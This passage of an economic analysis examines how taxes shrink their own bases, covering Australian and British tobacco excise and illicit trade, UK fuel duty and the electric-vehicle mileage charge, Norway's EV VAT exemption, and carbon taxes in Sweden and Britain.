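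In the same study, the researchers estimated that total tobacco use fell from 14,650 tonnes in 2017 to 10,300 tonnes in 2023. They subtracted legal tobacco and found that illegal use rose from 1,350 to 3,400 tonnes over the same period. Legal use therefore fell by 6,400 tonnes, while total use fell by 4,350. On these figures, about two thirds of the fall in legal use was tobacco people no longer smoked, and one third was tobacco they now bought illegally.

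That split is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the 28% decline runs from 13% to 40%, so the share due to less smoking could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The split also relies on figures for legal tobacco from an FTI Consulting report that the tobacco industry funded.

Quitting probably accounted for most of the early fall in taxed sales, but illegal trade probably accounted for most of the fall after 2022–23, when revenue collapsed. Okninski, Puljević and Gartner (2026), in *Further Developments to Strengthen Regulation and Enforcement against Illicit Tobacco Trade*, put daily smoking at 5.6% in 2025, a third lower than the 8.3% of 2022–23. The taxed base, as calculated above, fell by about 73% over roughly the same period. If each daily smoker smoked as much as before, quitting explains only about 30% of that decline, measured in logarithms. Most of the rest must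 come from smokers who left the legal market.

Shteyman reports that illegal sales have caused a A$12 billion budget shortfall since 2019. That is about the whole difference between peak revenue and the forecast for 2025–26, so it leaves none of the fall to be explained by the decline in smoking, which he also mentions. Tobacco Reporter's *Illicit Tobacco Costs Australia $6.8B, Report Says* (2026) cites the Australian Institute of Criminology's estimate that A$9.7 billion in excise was lost in 2024–25. The government could not expect to recover all of it even if illegal sales ended. With an elasticity of 0.9 at every price, a smoker who had to pay A$2.29 instead of 69 cents would buy only about a third as many cigarettes. That calculation extrapolates a long way from the prices people actually face, but it shows how much smaller the recoverable revenue could be.

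Lost excise also makes up nearly all of the A$10.3 billion that the Institute counts as the economic cost of illegal tobacco. Much of this is a transfer, since people who buy illegal tobacco pay far less than the legal price. The rest of the money goes to sellers, whose proceeds the Institute estimates at A$5.6 billion. The trade has also brought violence. Tobacco Reporter's *NSW Premier Backs Review of Tobacco Excise Tax* (2026) reports that more than 125 firebombings in Victoria have been linked to disputes over the trade.

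The latest figures suggest that the illegal market has stopped growing. Head Topics' *Australia's Illicit Tobacco Market Shrinks After Years of Growth, Government Data Shows*, a compilation of news reports, gives the Commissioner's new estimate as 5,893 tonnes, down from 5,972 the year before. The government credits enforcement, which has closed 1,300 shops. But the fall is only about 1%, and the estimate is so uncertain that the true volume could be as low as 4,453 tonnes. Cancer Council Australia's *New ABS estimates on illicit nicotine show need for urgent enforcement crackdown* supports more enforcement and opposes a lower excise, arguing that cheaper legal tobacco would increase smoking while illegal sales continued. That risk is real, but the PBO's prices suggest that many smokers can already buy cigarettes for less than a third of the legal price.

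### Britain's slower decline

Britain taxes cigarettes about as heavily as Australia does, so British revenue also peaks at an elasticity of about 1.3. Tobacco duties raised £10.4 billion in 2021, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs article *Legal tobacco sales halve in four years as black market booms*. The OBR expects them to raise £8 billion in 2025–26, about a quarter less, even though the per-unit duty on cigarettes has risen by 73% since 2020 and the duty on rolling tobacco has more than doubled.

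The OBR has repeatedly lowered its forecasts, and since November 2022 it has taken £2.7 billion off expected receipts for 2027–28. It gives three reasons: people went back to buying cigarettes abroad once pandemic travel restrictions ended, some smokers switched to vapes, and others took up heated tobacco. It does not cite more people giving up nicotine. Heated tobacco, which a device warms without burning, is taxed less than cigarettes. The duty on a 6-gram pack is £2.18, compared with nearly £10 on a £16 packet of cigarettes.

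Smokers can also cut their tax bill by rolling their own cigarettes. In *ASH Budget representation 2025*, a submission by the health charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), Branston, Reed and colleagues (2025) calculate that a typical hand-rolled cigarette carries 24 pence of duty, compared with 45 pence for a factory-made one. The share of smokers who mainly rolled their own rose from less than one in five in 1998 to four in ten by 2017. This switching costs the Treasury money and, as Branston and colleagues point out, does nothing for smokers' health.

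A government can limit such losses by taxing the substitutes. Britain planned to introduce a duty on vaping products in October 2026 and to raise tobacco duty at the same time, so that higher vape prices would not push people back to cigarettes. Branston and colleagues want the duty on rolling tobacco to be much higher, so that hand-rolled and factory-made cigarettes are taxed equally. But if vaping does much less harm than smoking, a corrective levy should tax it much less, and the Treasury will still lose money when smokers switch.

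The generational sales ban in the Tobacco and Vapes Bill will gradually remove the tax base by making it illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born from January 2009 onwards. The oldest of them turn 18 in 2027, and until then the ordinary age limit applies to them anyway. By 2029–30 the ban will affect buyers only up to the age of about 21, so the OBR expects it to cost only a little over 1% of current receipts that year. The loss will grow as each new cohort reaches adulthood. Eventually nobody will be able to buy tobacco legally, and no rate of duty will raise any revenue.

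Branston and colleagues argue that the Treasury gains overall when people stop smoking. They put the cost of smoking to the public finances in England at £16.5 billion in 2024, counting effects such as lower productivity, compared with £6.8 billion in duty. The estimates, which the consultancy Landman Economics produced for ASH, depend heavily on how much of smokers' ill health and unemployment is due to smoking. The argument applies only to smokers who quit, because when smokers switch to illegal cigarettes, the Treasury loses the duty and still bears the costs.

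### The dispute over Britain's illegal market

HMRC measures the illegal trade through the tax gap, the difference between the tax that is due in theory and the tax it collects. For 2023–24 it put the tobacco duty gap at 13.8%, or £1.4 billion, plus £400 million in VAT, according to ASH's *NEW official estimate of the illicit tobacco market* (2025). The gap had been 21.7% in 2006–07. For 2024–25, HMRC estimates that the lost duty fell slightly, to £1.3 billion. Britain raised tobacco taxes for nearly two decades while, on these figures, the illegal share of the market shrank.

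The IEA calls the official estimates "deeply flawed". Its case rests on the 52% fall in legal sales between 2021 and 2025, which no survey of smoking comes close to matching:

| Survey | Smoking rate at start | Smoking rate at end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and Lifestyle Survey, 2021–2024 | 12.7% | 9.1% | 28% |
| Annual Population Survey, 2021–2024 | 12.3% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Smoking Toolkit Study, 2021–2025 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 7% |

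The estimated share of tobacco that is untaxed depends heavily on which survey is used. A rough calculation can be made by assuming that nobody in Britain smoked untaxed tobacco in 2021 and that each smoker still smokes as much as then. If the number of smokers fell by 28%, legal sales in 2025 would imply that about 32% of consumption was untaxed. If it fell by only 7%, the untaxed share would be about 48%. Some people did smoke untaxed tobacco in 2021, so the true shares would be higher.

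Not all of that tobacco is illegal. The tax gap leaves out cigarettes that people buy legally abroad, which were unusually scarce in 2021 because of the pandemic. A study by the accountancy firm KPMG, described in Asian Trader's *Illicit cigarette market hit record high in UK*, found that no British duty was paid on 45% of the cigarettes smoked in Britain in 2025: 13% were bought legally abroad and 32.3% were counterfeit or contraband. If the 13% figure is right, nearly a fifth of consumption would be illegal even using the survey that shows the fastest decline in smoking. HMRC's estimate is therefore probably too low, unless the average smoker now smokes considerably less or the illegal market has grown sharply since 2023–24.

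Several of the critics have a financial interest. Philip Morris International, a tobacco company, commissioned the KPMG study. JTI, another tobacco company, uses its own market data and test purchases to dispute HMRC's figure in Asian Trader's *HMRC illegal trade cost estimate 'far too low', says JTI*. The IEA does not publish a full list of its donors, but British American Tobacco has previously confirmed giving it money. The British Heart Foundation and Cancer Research UK fund ASH, which has an interest in the health case for higher taxes. That case would be harder to make if the taxes mainly drove smokers to illegal sellers.

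Branston and colleagues reply that the evidence does not support the industry's claim that higher taxes cause smuggling. By their figures, the number of illegal cigarettes smoked in Britain fell from 15 billion in 2000, a fifth of the total, to 2 billion in 2023–24, about a tenth. They credit the fall to an anti-smuggling strategy that included border enforcement and a system for tracking packets. ASH prefers to measure the illegal trade by volume, which is sensible because the illegal share can rise when legal sales shrink, even if illegal sales do not grow.

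This is a fair answer for the 2000s, when taxes rose and the illegal trade clearly did not take over, but a weaker one for the years since 2021. The volumes come from HMRC, so they cannot be used to establish whether HMRC's recent estimates are right. Branston and colleagues also cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of smokers reported a recent illegal purchase, but it covers 2019 to 2022, before most of the drop in legal sales. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, has announced a review of the quality of HMRC's figures.

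Branston and colleagues want duty to rise each year by 5% more than inflation, instead of the present 2%, and expect their proposals as a whole to increase revenue in the short term. The higher duty would raise revenue only while the elasticity of legal demand stays below about 1.3. In Australia, tax increases stopped raising revenue once smokers had a cheap and convenient alternative, and neither higher rates nor moderate cuts are now likely to recover much of what was lost.

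## Fuel duties: a new technology removes the base

A smoker who quits stops paying tobacco duty and stops doing the harm the duty is meant to reduce. A motorist who switches from a petrol car to an electric one stops paying fuel duty and producing exhaust fumes, but still takes up road space and wears out the surface. In Britain, fuel duty raises about £24 billion a year, or £835 per household, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility. On current policy, nearly all of that revenue will disappear by the middle of the century.

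The Treasury does not class fuel duty as an environmental tax, but the duty does make a polluting activity more expensive. It can therefore shrink its own tax base, just as a deliberate corrective levy can.

### How the forecast works

The duty on petrol and diesel is 52.95 pence a litre, and value added tax (VAT) on the duty adds another 10.59 pence. To forecast revenue, the OBR multiplies the duty rate by the number of litres that drivers will buy, which it works out in three steps. It begins with the total distance that vehicles will travel. Car mileage depends on household consumption, van and lorry mileage depends on GDP, and both depend on the real cost of fuel for each kilometre. The OBR then takes away the share of the distance that electric vehicles will cover. Finally, it multiplies what is left by the amount of fuel an average vehicle uses per kilometre. In symbols,

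revenue = D × (1 − e) × f × t,

where D is distance, e is the electric share of it, f is fuel per unit of distance and t is the duty per litre.

As the electric share of driving grows, the government has to raise fuel duty faster and faster to collect the same revenue. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that drivers cover 100 billion miles a year, a fifth of them in electric cars, and that the other cars use a tenth of a litre per mile. A duty of 60 pence a litre, or 6 pence a mile, then raises £4.8 billion. If the electric share rises to 60%, revenue halves, and the government has to double the duty to get it back. At 90%, the duty would have to be £4.80 a litre, and most of the drivers still paying it would presumably buy electric cars too.

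The table shows which factor each kind of change affects.

| Change | Distance | Electric share | Fuel per mile | Duty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fuel duty | Falls | Rises | Falls slowly | Rises |
| More expensive oil | Falls | Rises | Falls slowly | No change |
| Minimum quota for electric car sales | Little change | Rises | No change | No change |
| More efficient engines | Rises slightly | Little change | Falls | No change |
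| Charge per mile on electric cars | Falls slightly | Falls | No change | No change |

People drive a little further when engines are more efficient, because each mile costs less. A higher oil price leads drivers to buy less fuel, much as a higher duty does, but the government collects no more duty on each litre, so its fuel duty revenue falls.

### A peak that depends on higher rates

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, puts fuel duty at £24 billion in 2026–27, £0.6 billion less than the year before, largely because higher pump prices have reduced demand. It forecasts that revenue will rise by £1.8 billion in 2027–28 and by £0.9 billion in 2028–29, when it peaks at £27 billion. Revenue then falls by about £2.1 billion by 2031–32, because the growing number of electric vehicles reduces revenue by more than higher rates raise it.

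This is a peak over time and does not mean that the duty rate will have passed the level that raises the most revenue. In 2031–32 a higher rate would still raise more money than a lower one, but it would apply to fewer litres than in earlier years.

The forecast also assumes a tax rise that may not happen. The government plans to raise the rate to 60.59 pence in July 2027 by reversing a "temporary" 5 pence cut from 2022 and adding an adjustment for inflation. Ministers have already put off the reversal five times. Parliament requires the OBR to base its forecasts on stated policy, so it has to assume that the increase will go ahead. This is the main reason its fuel duty forecasts have consistently been too high. The OBR calculates that if the rate stayed at its present level, receipts would be £4 billion a year lower on average from 2027–28 to 2031–32. They would then average about £22 billion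 a year, less than the duty raises now, and would already have peaked.

No government has raised the main rate since 2011. That year's Budget cut the rate by a penny and cancelled an "escalator" that would have increased the duty each year by a penny more than inflation. It also postponed that April's inflation increase to January 2012. The government later postponed the increase to August 2012 and then to January 2013, before cancelling it. Governments have cancelled another increase in most years since then.

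The OBR now puts the cumulative cost of the freezes and the 5 pence cut at £139 billion by 2027–28, compared with a duty that rose with inflation. A year earlier, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) put the cost up to 2026–27 at £120 billion, after allowing for the fuel people would not have bought at a higher rate. Most of the £19 billion difference is the cost for 2027–28, when the duty should raise about £26 billion.

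Electric cars have reduced revenue much less so far. Fuel duty raised £25.1 billion in 2022–23, or 1.0% of GDP, according to the OBR's *Updated electric vehicle assumptions and their fiscal implications*. In 2025–26 it raised between £24 billion and £25 billion at the same rate per litre. So the base shrank by no more than about 4% in three years, but receipts fell to 0.8% of GDP because prices and the economy grew while the rate stayed the same. Of the four causes of falling revenue, inflation has accounted for most of the loss so far.

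The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026) projects that fuel duty receipts will fall to 0.1% of GDP by about 2045–46 and then approach zero. It assumes that sales of new petrol and diesel cars and vans will end by 2035, and sales of new diesel lorries by 2040, as the government plans. It also assumes that the duty will rise with inflation every year. If the rate stayed frozen instead, receipts would reach 0.1% of GDP in about 2042–43, only about three years earlier.

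The government will lose some VAT as well. VAT on petrol and diesel for cars raised about £6.2 billion in 2025–26. The OBR assumes that drivers will spend the money they save on other things, but some of those carry little or no VAT, so the government recovers only part of the loss.

### Mandates, engines and prices

The main policy behind the switch to electric cars is the zero-emission vehicle mandate, which took effect in January 2024. It sets a minimum share of each manufacturer's sales that must be zero-emission, and for cars this reaches 80% in 2030. Electric cars had grown quickly without the mandate, from 0.5% of new car sales in 2017–18 to 16.5% in 2022–23, but growth had slowed. In November 2023 the OBR based its sales forecast on the path of the mandate, and cut the share it expected electric cars to reach in 2027 from 67% to 38%. This slower switch to electric cars added £0.7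 billion a year to its forecast of fuel duty revenue.

More efficient engines began to reduce the base before electric cars did. Fuel duty has been falling as a share of GDP since 1998–99, almost two decades before electric cars reached 1% of new sales, so electric cars cannot explain the early decline. More efficient engines probably explain some of it, and the duty freeze has added to the decline since 2011.

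The duty has fallen in real terms since 2011, so it has not put more pressure on drivers each year. It has still given them a reason to switch, because the driver of a petrol car pays roughly 6 pence a mile in duty and the driver of an electric car pays none. The OBR does not say how much of the expected loss comes from the mandate, better engines or the duty, and its description of the forecasting model gives no price elasticity. But its forecasts give some idea of how much prices matter.

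The 14% duty increase planned for July 2027 would apply for nine months of 2027–28, so the average rate for the year would rise by about 11%. The OBR expects receipts to rise by only 7%, which implies that the number of taxed litres falls by about 3%. Even if the higher duty caused all of that fall, a 1% rise in the duty would shrink the base by only about 0.3%, far less than the 1% at which revenue peaks. This calculation is rough, because economic growth and cheaper oil should increase demand in the same year and offset part of the duty's effect. Still, there is plenty of room for a higher duty to raise more money.

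The best guide to how tax affects the choice of car is the OBR's estimate for the charge of 3 pence a mile on electric cars, which starts in April 2028. The OBR expects the charge to reduce electric car sales by 440,000 by 2030–31, before counting the effect of other measures. That is about 7% of the roughly six million electric cars it expects people to buy over the period. The exemption from fuel duty is worth about twice as much per mile, so by the same reasoning it would account for around 15% of sales. The real share could be higher, because the charge applies for only the last three of the six years the estimate covers. Even so, most buyers would choose an electric car without the tax advantage.

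The mandate also limits how much prices can affect sales of electric cars. If higher running costs deter buyers from electric cars, a manufacturer still has to meet its quota, either by cutting the price of its electric cars or by selling fewer petrol ones. A higher fuel duty would help manufacturers reach the quota but might not raise sales much beyond it. But the quota does not completely fix the number of electric cars. In October 2026 the OBR slightly raised its forecast of revenue from the new charge, because high fuel prices were making drivers switch faster than it had expected.

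### A charge per mile

The government calls the charge electric vehicle excise duty (eVED). Plug-in hybrids, which run on both petrol and mains electricity, will pay half the full rate, or 1.5 pence a mile. The average driver of a battery-electric car covers 8,500 miles a year and so will pay £255. The UK government's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026) says that owners will give a mileage reading when they renew their annual vehicle tax and estimate how far they will drive in the coming year. They will pay based on that estimate and settle the difference at the end of the year. Officials will be able to compare the readings with those from the MOT, the annual roadworthiness test.

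In its 2025 forecast, the OBR expected the charge to raise £1.1 billion in 2028–29 and £1.9 billion in 2030–31. Without any change in behaviour, it would raise £2.1 billion in 2030–31. Fewer electric cars and slightly less driving therefore reduce the expected revenue by about a tenth, a small loss for a tax that people can avoid by buying a different car.

The charge will replace only about a quarter of the fuel duty that the government loses. By 2050–51, when more than 90% of cars on the road should be fully electric, it would raise about £7 billion in today's prices, or 0.15% of GDP. Over the preceding two decades fuel duty would fall from about 0.7% of GDP to 0.1%. The OBR gives two reasons for the gap:

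- Electric cars will pay only about half as much per mile as petrol and diesel cars pay in fuel duty.
- Electric vans, lorries and other vehicles will pay nothing, although such vehicles now contribute 35–40% of fuel duty.

Half of the remaining 60–65% is 30–33%, which is still more than a quarter. The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from how the two taxes rise. The charge will follow the consumer prices index, while the OBR assumes that fuel duty would have followed the retail prices index, which usually rises faster. The OBR estimates that the charge would replace about a third of the loss if it rose with earnings instead.

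The government has also committed around 80% of the charge's first three years of revenue to encouraging people to buy electric vehicles, the same cars that the charge applies to. The support includes grants to buyers and an increase in the price above which owners of electric cars pay an annual supplement, from £40,000 to £50,000 in April 2026. The OBR expects the other Budget measures to offset 320,000 of the 440,000 lost sales, leaving a net loss of 120,000, or 2% of the total. But the higher threshold alone will cost £0.5 billion in 2030–31, over a quarter of what the charge raises that year.

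### The objection that it taxes the cleaner choice

The UK government's *The introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026) summarises the 5,133 responses to the consultation on the charge. A common objection was that low running costs are an important reason to buy an electric car, so taxing each mile could slow the move away from petrol. The government accepts part of this in its impact note, where its modelling suggests that some people will keep their petrol and diesel cars for longer, which could increase greenhouse gas emissions.

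The government replies that all cars cause congestion and wear out the roads, and that drivers of electric cars will still pay much less tax per mile than drivers of petrol ones. The argument is sound in principle, since Pigou's rule would charge electric cars for the harm they still do. Fuel duty used to charge for pollution, congestion and road wear together, because every car burned fuel. Once cars no longer burn fuel, the government needs another way to charge for the harms that remain.

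A flat rate per mile is a poor measure of congestion, though. A mile on an empty country road at night costs the same 3 pence as a mile through a city centre at rush hour, where the delay to other people is far greater. New York's toll distinguishes between places, but the British government has ruled out charging by where people drive, to protect their privacy. The charge also reflects road wear poorly as long as it exempts lorries, which damage roads far more than cars do. The government says that vans and lorries are exempt at first because fewer of them have gone electric. The exemption avoids discouraging the switch, but the same argument would have justified exempting cars a few years ago.

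Owners of plug-in hybrids complain that they will pay twice. If a petrol car pays 6 pence a mile in fuel duty, a plug-in hybrid that covers half its distance on electricity will pay about 3 pence in fuel duty and 1.5 pence in the new charge. The total of 4.5 pence is halfway between the 6 pence for a petrol car and the 3 pence for a battery-electric one. But an owner who never plugs the car in will pay about 7.5 pence, more than the owner of an ordinary petrol car that uses the same amount of fuel. An owner who always drives on electricity will pay only 1.5 pence, half the rate for a battery-electric car. The UK government accepts that driving habits vary, but considers it impractical to make drivers report their electric and petrol miles separately.

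The tax incentive to choose electric over petrol is the difference in tax between them. The new charge will cut that difference from about 6 pence a mile to 3 pence. The government could have kept the incentive unchanged, and raised more money, by increasing fuel duty by the same amount per mile. Instead, it has postponed even the increases it had already announced.

### Norway

Norway waited until nearly all new cars sold were electric before it began to withdraw its largest tax break for them. Electric cars made up 95% of new sales when it presented its 2026 budget, according to the government's *Main tax policy features*. But most cars on the road were older, and seven in ten still ran on fossil fuel, according to The Financial Express' *Norway proposes widening EV tax to include mass market Tesla models*. Fuel taxes therefore still raised a substantial but shrinking sum.

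| Tax (NOK billion) | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road usage tax on petrol | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Road usage tax on diesel | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| One-off registration tax | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Traffic insurance tax | 10.6 | 10.0 | 9.3 |

Together these taxes lose about a tenth of their revenue in two years. Revenue from the petrol tax falls by 16%. Revenue from the diesel tax recovers slightly in 2026 because the government proposed to raise the rate by NOK 0.25 a litre more than inflation. Without that increase, diesel revenue would have kept falling, to about NOK 6.1 billion.

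The larger cost came from exempting electric cars from VAT, which Norway charges at 25% on most goods. The exemption was complete at first and later applied up to a price of 500,000 kroner. By the 2026 budget proposal, it was costing NOK 17.5 billion a year, according to electrive's *Norway to phase out electric vehicle VAT exemption from 2027* (2025). That is more than Norway expected to collect in 2025 from its road usage taxes on fuel and its registration tax combined. The exemption helped build the electric fleet, but as electric cars took over the market, it came to subsidize almost every new car.

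The government concluded that Norway had in effect met its goal of making all new cars electric, and proposed to end the VAT exemption in 2027. Parliament agreed on a slower timetable. Electrive's *Norway to keep tax breaks for electric cars a little longer* (2025) reports that the exemption covers the first 300,000 kroner of the price in 2026 and the first 150,000 in 2027. It ends in 2028, according to EVmagz. The cheapest version of Norway's best-selling car, the Tesla Model Y, cost 422,000 kroner when the government made its proposal. At that price, a buyer would pay 30,500 kroner in VAT in 2026, 68,000 in 2027 and 105,500 from 2028.

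Alongside the change to VAT, Norway's government proposed to add 20,000 to 30,000 kroner to the one-off tax on petrol and diesel cars and to raise fuel taxes. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, expected electric cars to keep well over 90% of the market as a result. Britain would also protect some of the advantage of electric cars if it went ahead with its fuel duty increase in 2027. If it froze the duty again, the new mileage charge would reduce that advantage without a fuel duty increase to offset it.

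The Norwegian government expected the lower VAT threshold to bring in an extra NOK 4 billion a year from 2026, more than the whole road usage tax on petrol brings in. VAT is a more secure source of revenue than fuel tax because it depends on the price of the car and no longer on what powers it. But it does not charge for road use. Someone who drives 2,000 kilometres a year pays the same VAT on a car as someone who drives 20,000, so the tax gives owners no reason to drive less. Britain's mileage charge will give them one from 2028, but it will start at an earlier stage of the transition to electric cars and is likely to reduce sales of them.

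## Carbon taxes: a rising rate on falling emissions

While Britain was freezing its fuel duty, Sweden kept raising its carbon tax. The tax began in 1991 at SEK 250 (about €23) per tonne of carbon dioxide and is SEK 1,520 for natural gas and coal in 2026, according to the Government of Sweden's *Sweden's carbon tax*. That is an average increase of 5.3% a year. A litre of a given fuel always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide, so Sweden can tax fuel by volume or weight, as it does with its older fuel taxes, without measuring emissions.

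### The race between rate and base

Carbon tax revenue can rise for decades while emissions fall, if the rate rises fast enough to offset the shrinking base. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and charges 100 a tonne, which raises 10 billion. It then increases the rate by 5% a year. Emissions fall by 3% a year for the first 20 years and 8% a year after that.

| Year | Rate per tonne | Emissions (million tonnes) | Revenue (billion) |
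|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 163 | 74 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 265 | 54 | 14.4 |
| 30 | 432 | 24 | 10.2 |
| 40 | 704 | 10 | 7.2 |

In the first period revenue grows by about 1.9% a year, because 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185. In the second period it falls by 3.4% a year, because 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966. To keep revenue steady while emissions fall by 8% a year, the government would have to raise the rate by 8.7% a year. By year 40 emissions are down by 90%, but revenue is only 28% below its starting level because the tax per tonne is seven times as high.

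These figures leave out inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, a 5% increase in the rate is worth about 2.9% in real terms, and revenue in the first 20 years only keeps up with prices.

The percentage fall in emissions tends to grow each year even if the country cuts no more tonnes than before. An annual cut of 2.5 million tonnes is 2.5% of the original 100 million, but 10% once only 25 million are left. When emissions are n years from zero, that year's cut removes 1/n of what remains. Revenue peaks when that fraction equals the yearly percentage increase in the tax rate. With a 5% increase, the peak comes about 20 years before emissions reach zero, however long the whole decline takes. Raising the rate by 10% a year would delay the peak by only ten years.

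### Sweden's revenue since 1991

Sweden's carbon tax revenue probably peaked around 2010, long before the rate stopped rising. Tax Foundation's *Looking Back on 30 Years of Carbon Taxes in Sweden* (2023) reports that revenue had decreased slightly over the previous decade, with the rate at SEK 1,190. Revenue fell by SEK 0.8 billion in 2019 (Statistics Sweden, *Environmentally motivated subsidies and preliminary environmental tax revenue 2019*) but rose again in 2021 (Statistics Sweden, *Environmental accounts*, 2022).

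Falling emissions are only part of the explanation, because Sweden has also changed what it taxes. Since 2005 its main principle has been that each source of emissions should face either the carbon tax or the price of a permit in the European Union's emissions trading system. Industry covered by the trading system is now entirely exempt from the tax. A factory that moved into the system left the tax base even if it emitted as much as before. Sweden made up some of the loss by charging more to industry outside the system, whose reduced rate it had phased out by 2018.

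The carbon tax covered about 36% of Sweden's greenhouse gas emissions in 2023, according to the OECD's *Carbon pricing in Sweden*. Adding the trading system brings the total to 69%. The Swedish government gives a figure of more than 95%, but it counts only carbon dioxide from fossil sources. The OECD total also includes gases such as methane from livestock, which neither the tax nor the trading system covers.

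Since July 2018, Sweden has taxed the biofuel that suppliers must blend into petrol and diesel at the same rate as the fossil fuel it replaces. Blending in more biofuel therefore doesn't reduce the tax collected per litre, but suppliers no longer save tax by doing it, so emissions cuts from blending depend on the blending mandate.

The rate has also almost stopped rising. It rose by less than 1% in 2026, from SEK 1,510, according to the International Energy Agency's *Government Bill 1990/91:19*. If the rates on other fuels follow the same path, revenue will fall whenever taxed emissions drop by a larger percentage than the rate rises. The rate per tonne varies for fuels other than gas and coal, so the headline rate is not a reliable guide to what motorists pay.

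Sweden can offset lost carbon tax revenue with an older tax on the same fuels. According to the Tax Foundation, it has taxed petrol since 1924 and diesel since 1937, at first purely to raise money. When carbon tax revenue fell by SEK 0.8 billion in 2019, revenue from the energy tax on fuels rose by SEK 1.3 billion. Total environmental tax revenue reached SEK 101 billion that year, the most since the series began in 1993. But Statistics Sweden's *Environmental taxes 2023 and industry allocated environmental taxes 2022* shows that this revenue has been declining as a share of GDP since 2016, when it was 2.15%.

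### Britain's carbon price support

When the base of a carbon tax shrinks and the rate does not rise, receipts fall, as they did in Britain. In April 2013 the government introduced carbon price support, a tax on fossil fuels used to generate electricity, to top up the price that power stations paid for permits in the European trading system. Receipts peaked two years later, according to *Emissions and our tax forecasts*, a working paper for the OBR (Todd, Taylor and Gardiner, 2023). The government then froze the rate at £18 a tonne.

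The table gives their figures for receipts. Dividing these by £18 shows roughly how many tonnes were taxed. The last column shows the rate that would have raised £1.2 billion from those tonnes, assuming a higher rate would not have reduced emissions further.

| Financial year | Receipts | Taxed emissions | Rate needed to raise £1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | £1.2 billion | 67 million tonnes | £18 |
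| 2021–22 | £0.7 billion | 39 million tonnes | £31 |
| 2027–28 (2023 forecast) | £0.2 billion | 11 million tonnes | £108 |

Taxed emissions fell by about 28 million tonnes in each six-year period, a drop of 42% in the first and 71% in the second. To keep its revenue constant, a government would have had to multiply the rate by six over the twelve years, and few of the remaining power stations would have stayed open at that rate.

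Most of the early loss came from coal. Coal supplied around a third of Britain's electricity in 2014 and none ten years later, according to the UK government's *UK fossil fuel incentives and subsidies inventory*. At first, power companies replaced much of it with gas, which releases roughly half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, so the Treasury kept part of the revenue. When wind or solar power replaces gas, the Treasury loses the rest. Tax returns that HMRC has published fit this sequence. The amount of gas companies declared rose strongly until 2016–17, levelled off, then fell substantially in 2023–24 and 2024–25.

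This decline is hard to see in the headline statistics, because companies pay carbon price support together with the climate change levy, a tax on the energy that businesses use. The two taxes together raised £1.76 billion in 2015–16 and £1.93 billion in 2021–22. Subtracting the receipts from carbon price support suggests that the climate change levy roughly doubled, from about £0.6 billion to £1.2 billion, which more than offset the fall in carbon price support. HMRC warns that any such split is uncertain.

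In April 2026 the government announced that it would abolish carbon price support from April 2028. The Treasury said the tax "has done its job" because coal has gone and the trading scheme now gives generators a strong enough reason to cut emissions (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2026). Asked what abolition would cost, it gave no figure but said revenue would decline significantly anyway as the tax base shrank (Parallel Parliament, *Carbon Emissions*, 2026). If the 2023 forecast for 2027–28 was about right, abolition will cost around £0.2 billion a year at first, and less each year after that.

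Consumers should gain more from the abolition than the Treasury loses. When a gas plant sets the market price of electricity, a tax on gas raises the price of all the power sold at that moment, including power from wind farms that pay no tax. If gas supplies a quarter of the electricity, consumers pay the extra cost on four units for every unit taxed. As gas loses market share, the revenue shrinks much faster than the cost to consumers, as long as gas plants still set the price. In a news report by Twidale, a research associate at the consultancy Aurora Energy Research called the abolition a positive step towards lower electricity prices.

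Gas plants will still have to buy permits in the UK Emissions Trading Scheme, which replaced the European one in Britain in 2021. The government sets the number of permits and the market sets their price, so cutting the number by 1% raises more money only if the price rises by more than 1%. Receipts grew from £0.3 billion in 2012–13 to £6.1 billion in 2022–23, partly because the government gave away a smaller share of the permits for free. In the last few years, though, the price mattered more. It rose from £21 in 2020 to £73 in 2022 and fell to £35 in 2024, according to the OBR's *Emissions trading scheme (UK ETS)*. A trading scheme can therefore make up for a shrinking base without a vote to raise the rate, but its revenue can also halve in two years for reasons that have little to do with emissions.

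### How much of the fall the price caused

Emissions would have fallen somewhat even without a carbon price. When a tax covers a whole country, researchers usually have to construct a comparison to estimate how much they would have fallen.

Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, compared Sweden's transport emissions with those of a "synthetic Sweden", an average of other rich countries weighted to match Sweden's transport emissions in the decades before 1990. From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's actual emissions were almost 11% lower than the synthetic ones in an average year. Sweden had also begun to charge value added tax on petrol in 1990, but Andersson attributed about 6 of the 11 percentage points to the carbon tax alone. The method cannot fully separate the effect of the tax from that of other factors specific to Sweden, such as the depth of its recession in the early 1990s.

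Andersson also found that motorists reacted about three times as strongly to a change in the carbon tax as to an equal change in the price of petrol before tax. One likely reason is that they expect a tax to last but think the oil price may soon fall. If so, a treasury that uses ordinary price elasticities to forecast carbon tax revenue will overestimate the revenue and underestimate the cut in emissions.

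The estimated effect on industry is larger. *The Effect of Carbon Pricing on Firm Emissions* (Martinsson, Sajtos and colleagues, 2024) follows Swedish manufacturing firms over 26 years and calculates that the sector's emissions in 2015 would have been roughly 30% higher without carbon pricing, so pricing had cut them by about 23%. The study covers a longer period than Andersson's, which gave firms more time to replace equipment.

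Researchers disagree most about Britain. Leroutier (2022), in *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonization*, compared Britain with a synthetic version of it built from other European countries, and found that the carbon price support tax cut power-sector emissions by 20–26% in an average year between 2013 and 2017. Abrell, Kosch and Rausch (2022), in *How Effective Is Carbon Pricing?*, estimated a 6.2% cut for 2013–2016. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each plant's output from fuel and carbon prices, then ran it without the tax. Their method captures the switch from coal to existing gas plants. Leroutier's also captures coal plants that closed because of the tax, but it may include the effects of other British policies introduced at about the same time. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

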